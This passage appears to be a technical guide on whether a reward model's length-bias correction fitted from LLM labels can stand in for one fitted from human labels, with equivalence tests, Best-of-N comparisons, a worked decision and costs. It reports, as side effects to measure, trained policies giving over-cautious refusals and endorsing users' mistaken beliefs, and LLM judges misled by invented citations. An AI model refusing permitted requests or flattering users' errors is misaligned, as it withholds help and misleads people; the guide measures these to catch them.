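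Next, the developer trains one reward model on each set of labels and fits a length correction to each model's scores with the same formula. The developer needs two models because new labels don't affect a regression on an existing model's scores. The regression should compare responses within prompts, as Best-of-N and reinforcement learning do.

The developer then puts the two coefficients on a common scale and calculates a confidence interval for their difference. Resampling the prompts and refitting both corrections shows how much the difference varies with the choice of prompts. Training each reward model several times shows how much the difference varies between runs.

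Checking whether the two coefficients' separate intervals overlap is not a substitute for testing the difference between them. Suppose the coefficients are 0.30 and 0.42, each with a margin of error of 0.07. The intervals overlap, but the difference is 0.12, with a margin of about 0.10 if the errors are independent, so the true difference is unlikely to be zero.

A difference near zero with a narrow interval suggests that the two corrections are interchangeable, and a large difference suggests that they are not. Neither result is conclusive, because the effect on the policy depends on the starting model.

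### Swapping the corrections

The developer now tests each reward model with its own correction and, separately, with the other model's. The uncorrected models serve as a baseline. The corrections are interchangeable only if swapping them makes little difference to either reward model, and a result in one direction doesn't establish the result in the other.

Lamparth and colleagues propose a similar comparison between human and LLM audit data and recommend using at least two starting models from different families. Their test shows only whether the two corrections lead to different categories of outcome, so the developer should also compare the sizes of the effects.

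Best-of-N requires the least work, so it is a good first test. The developer generates the candidate responses once, then selects the highest-scoring one under each version of the reward model. If both versions give the same response for 80% of the prompts, graders need to compare responses only for the other 20%. Always taking the top response corresponds to very strong optimisation. To imitate training with a particular $\beta$, the developer can instead sample a candidate with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward.

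Linear length corrections applied to the same reward model differ only in how much they subtract per token. A developer can therefore try a range of coefficients once, record quality and the other measures at each, and look up the effect of any later swap. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a similar range of strengths when a correction lowers quality. If a weaker version beats the uncorrected model, the correction was too strong; otherwise, it has probably removed something useful.

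Best-of-N can't show every effect of training, since it only chooses among responses the starting model already writes. The TriviaQA losses appeared on a kind of question that training did not focus on. Short reinforcement-learning runs can reveal such effects, but their results vary a lot. With four runs at the larger penalty, the interval for TriviaQA accuracy extended about 11 points either way. If most of that uncertainty comes from variation between runs, narrowing the interval to 3 points either way would take more than 50 runs. For most developers, a few runs can rule out a large loss but not a small one.

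### Choosing the measures, the grader and the margins

The developer should measure quality, length, stated confidence and sycophancy. Refusals are also worth measuring, because Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who found over-cautious refusals in policies trained with a similar length penalty. Questions with known answers are the safest measure of accuracy, while open-ended responses need a grader.

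The LLM judge and the people whose labels produced the corrections should not grade the policies, because each would tend to favour the policy that matches its own preferences. A different LLM is only partly independent, because LLM judges make many of the same mistakes.

Even a recent model can be a poor grader for comparing two corrections. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to make wrong answers more persuasive and right answers less so. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99% of the time when the wrong one sounded more assertive, but only 79% of the time when the wrong one contained invented citations. For Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, the figures were 93% and 51%. If one correction leads a policy to cite more authorities, a grader with this weakness could wrongly score the change as an improvement.

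Instructions that warned Gemma about the bias raised its accuracy on invented citations from 51% to 75%. But Yin and colleagues also tried a separate critic model whose training covered four other biases, and it lowered accuracy in five of nine tests on new biases. Developers should therefore test any fix for the grader on the traits that the corrections might change.

The margins should reflect how much change would matter to users, and the developer should set them before seeing the results. By default, Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as real if it exceeds the sampling error. This is reasonable for detecting side effects, but it would make interchangeability too easy to establish, because a small, noisy study would rarely find a difference.

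An equivalence test assumes at the start that two corrections differ by at least the margin. They pass only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin. With a 90% interval, two corrections whose true difference equals the margin have at most about a 5% chance of passing. The corrections must pass on every measure, so adding measures makes the test stricter.

### Using trusted labels to decide whether to correct

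Before comparing two corrections, a developer may want to know whether to correct at all. Xu and colleagues, who compared fifteen LLM judges on overviews of the Moon, propose a check that uses a small number of trusted comparisons from people or a stronger LLM judge. The developer applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do.

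The check was tested on 60 sets of responses from five judges. The trusted labels were drawn 100 times for each set, which gave 6,000 decisions for each number of labels.

| Trusted labels | Useful corrections approved | Harmful corrections approved (of 6,000 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 2 |
| 10 | 34% | 0 |
| 20 | 49% | 0 |
| 40 | 59% | 0 |
| 60 | 51% | 0 |

The check made no false approvals with ten or more labels, but the 6,000 decisions are not independent, because they come from only 60 sets. Xu and colleagues calculate that the share of sets with a false approval could still be as high as 6%. Even with 40 labels, the check also rejected about two in five corrections that would have helped.

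If human preferences are the standard, people should provide the trusted labels used to test a transferred correction. A strong LLM judge that favors detailed answers could disagree with people about whether a length correction is an improvement.

Passing this check suggests only that the transferred correction is better than none, not that it works as well as one fitted to the right judge. If two corrections disagree on 8 of 40 trusted pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a margin of error of about 14 points, which is far too wide for an equivalence test.

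### Showing the same content at two lengths

Ordinary comparisons can't separate a judge's length bias from real differences in quality. Xu and colleagues solve this by showing judges a short and a long version of the same content. The long version adds empty elaboration to each statement, so both versions have the same quality by design. In their model, the probability that the judge prefers the long version when it comes first is

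$$P(\text{long} \succ \text{short}) = \sigma(c + \kappa),$$

where $c$ is the bias toward elaboration and $\kappa$ is the preference for the first position. Quality has dropped out of the formula. When the long version comes second, the probability that the judge prefers it is $\sigma(c - \kappa)$.

For example, suppose a judge chooses the long version 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. Converting these to score gaps gives $c + \kappa = 0.85$ and $c - \kappa = 0.41$. The bias toward elaboration, $c$, is therefore 0.63, and the position preference, $\kappa$, is 0.22.

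Xu and colleagues tried this with four LLM judges and between 8 and 40 pieces of content. Because both versions shared one quality score, one value of the bias now fit the data better than others, and its advantage grew with the amount of content. The estimate still shrinks toward zero if the fitting procedure heavily penalises differences in quality, so that penalty should be weak.

A developer could give the same long and short versions of each response to people and to an LLM judge, then estimate the bias of each separately. The estimates would show whether one favors padding more than the other, which the developer can't tell from their verdicts on ordinary responses. Comparisons between responses with different content would put the two estimates on a common scale. The same versions also work for reward models, where the bias is the average score gap between the long and short versions.

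The method assumes the two versions are equally good. If readers value brevity, the elaborated version is worse, and their dislike of it isn't a bias. The estimate also applies only to the kind of extra words tested. A judge that doesn't overrate empty elaboration may still overrate repetition or unnecessary examples.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer has a reward model trained on human labels and wants to use a length correction fitted to a model trained on LLM labels. After rescaling, the human-based coefficient is 0.30 points per 100 tokens and the LLM-based one is 0.42. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so the coefficients probably differ, but the developer still needs to know whether the difference matters.

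The developer samples 16 responses to each of 2,000 ordinary prompts from each of two starting models, A and B. The two corrections lead to different choices on 400 of the prompts for each model. For model A, independent graders prefer the choice made with the LLM-based correction in 188 of the 400 cases. If identical choices count as ties, the LLM-based correction has a win rate of 49.4% across all 2,000 prompts.

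In another 1,000 prompts, the user has a mistaken belief. For model A, the swap adds an endorsement of the belief on 55 prompts and removes one on 30, so the endorsement rate rises by 2.5 percentage points. The table gives all the results with 90% intervals.

| Effect of the swap | Margin | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 48% to 52% | 49.4% (48.6 to 50.2) | 49.8% (49.0 to 50.6) |
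| Length in tokens | ±15 | −7 (−9 to −5) | −6 (−8 to −4) |
| Stated confidence in points | ±2 | +0.6 (0.1 to 1.1) | +0.4 (−0.1 to 0.9) |
| Endorsement of mistaken beliefs in points | ±3 | +2.5 (1.0 to 4.0) | +0.5 (−0.9 to 1.9) |

The swap passes on every measure for model B. For model A it fails on endorsement, because the interval extends to 4.0 points and the margin is 3. The true increase may still be acceptable, but the test hasn't shown that it is. A likely cause is that model A's endorsing responses are shorter than its other responses, so the larger length penalty favours them.

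If the true increase is 2.5 points, the developer would need about 9,100 prompts to narrow the interval enough to pass. Keeping the human-based correction for model A makes more sense. For model B, the developer could use the LLM-based correction if a few training runs reveal no larger effects. These results don't show whether the human-based correction would suit the reward model trained on LLM labels.

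### When refitting is cheaper than testing

If a correction uses only a reward model's own scores, refitting it takes seconds and needs no new labels. The developer then has no reason to borrow a correction from another judge's model, or to test whether borrowing would be safe. The developer still has to check that the refitted correction improves the policy, but a borrowed one would need that check too.

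Transfer is more attractive when fitting a correction requires human labels, as it does for regressions on human verdicts and for most retraining methods. But the test also requires human labels, on the same pairs the LLM judge labels, so a developer who can compare the two corrections already has the labels needed to fit the human one. The test saves money only if its result makes later rounds of human labelling unnecessary.

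Suppose a human comparison costs $2, so fitting a correction with 1,000 of them costs $2,000. In the worked example, human graders would also compare 800 pairs of selected responses for $1,600, and checking 200 sycophancy labels might bring the extra cost to $2,000. If the swap passes, the developer saves $2,000 at each later update and recovers the cost of the test after one. If the swap has only an even chance of passing, the expected savings cover the cost after two updates. The result becomes outdated when the LLM judge, its prompt or the starting model changes, so a developer who changes one of these at every update will never recover the cost.

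The trusted-label check is much cheaper. Xu and colleagues estimate that 40 labels from a strong LLM judge cost about $0.14, ten times the cost of the cheap judge's own comparisons for one set of responses. Spread over 100 similar sets, the labels add only about 10% to the cost of the comparisons. Forty human labels at $2 each would cost $80. For a developer who can't afford 1,000 human labels, the check is a practical way to catch a harmful correction, provided the later responses resemble the ones people checked.
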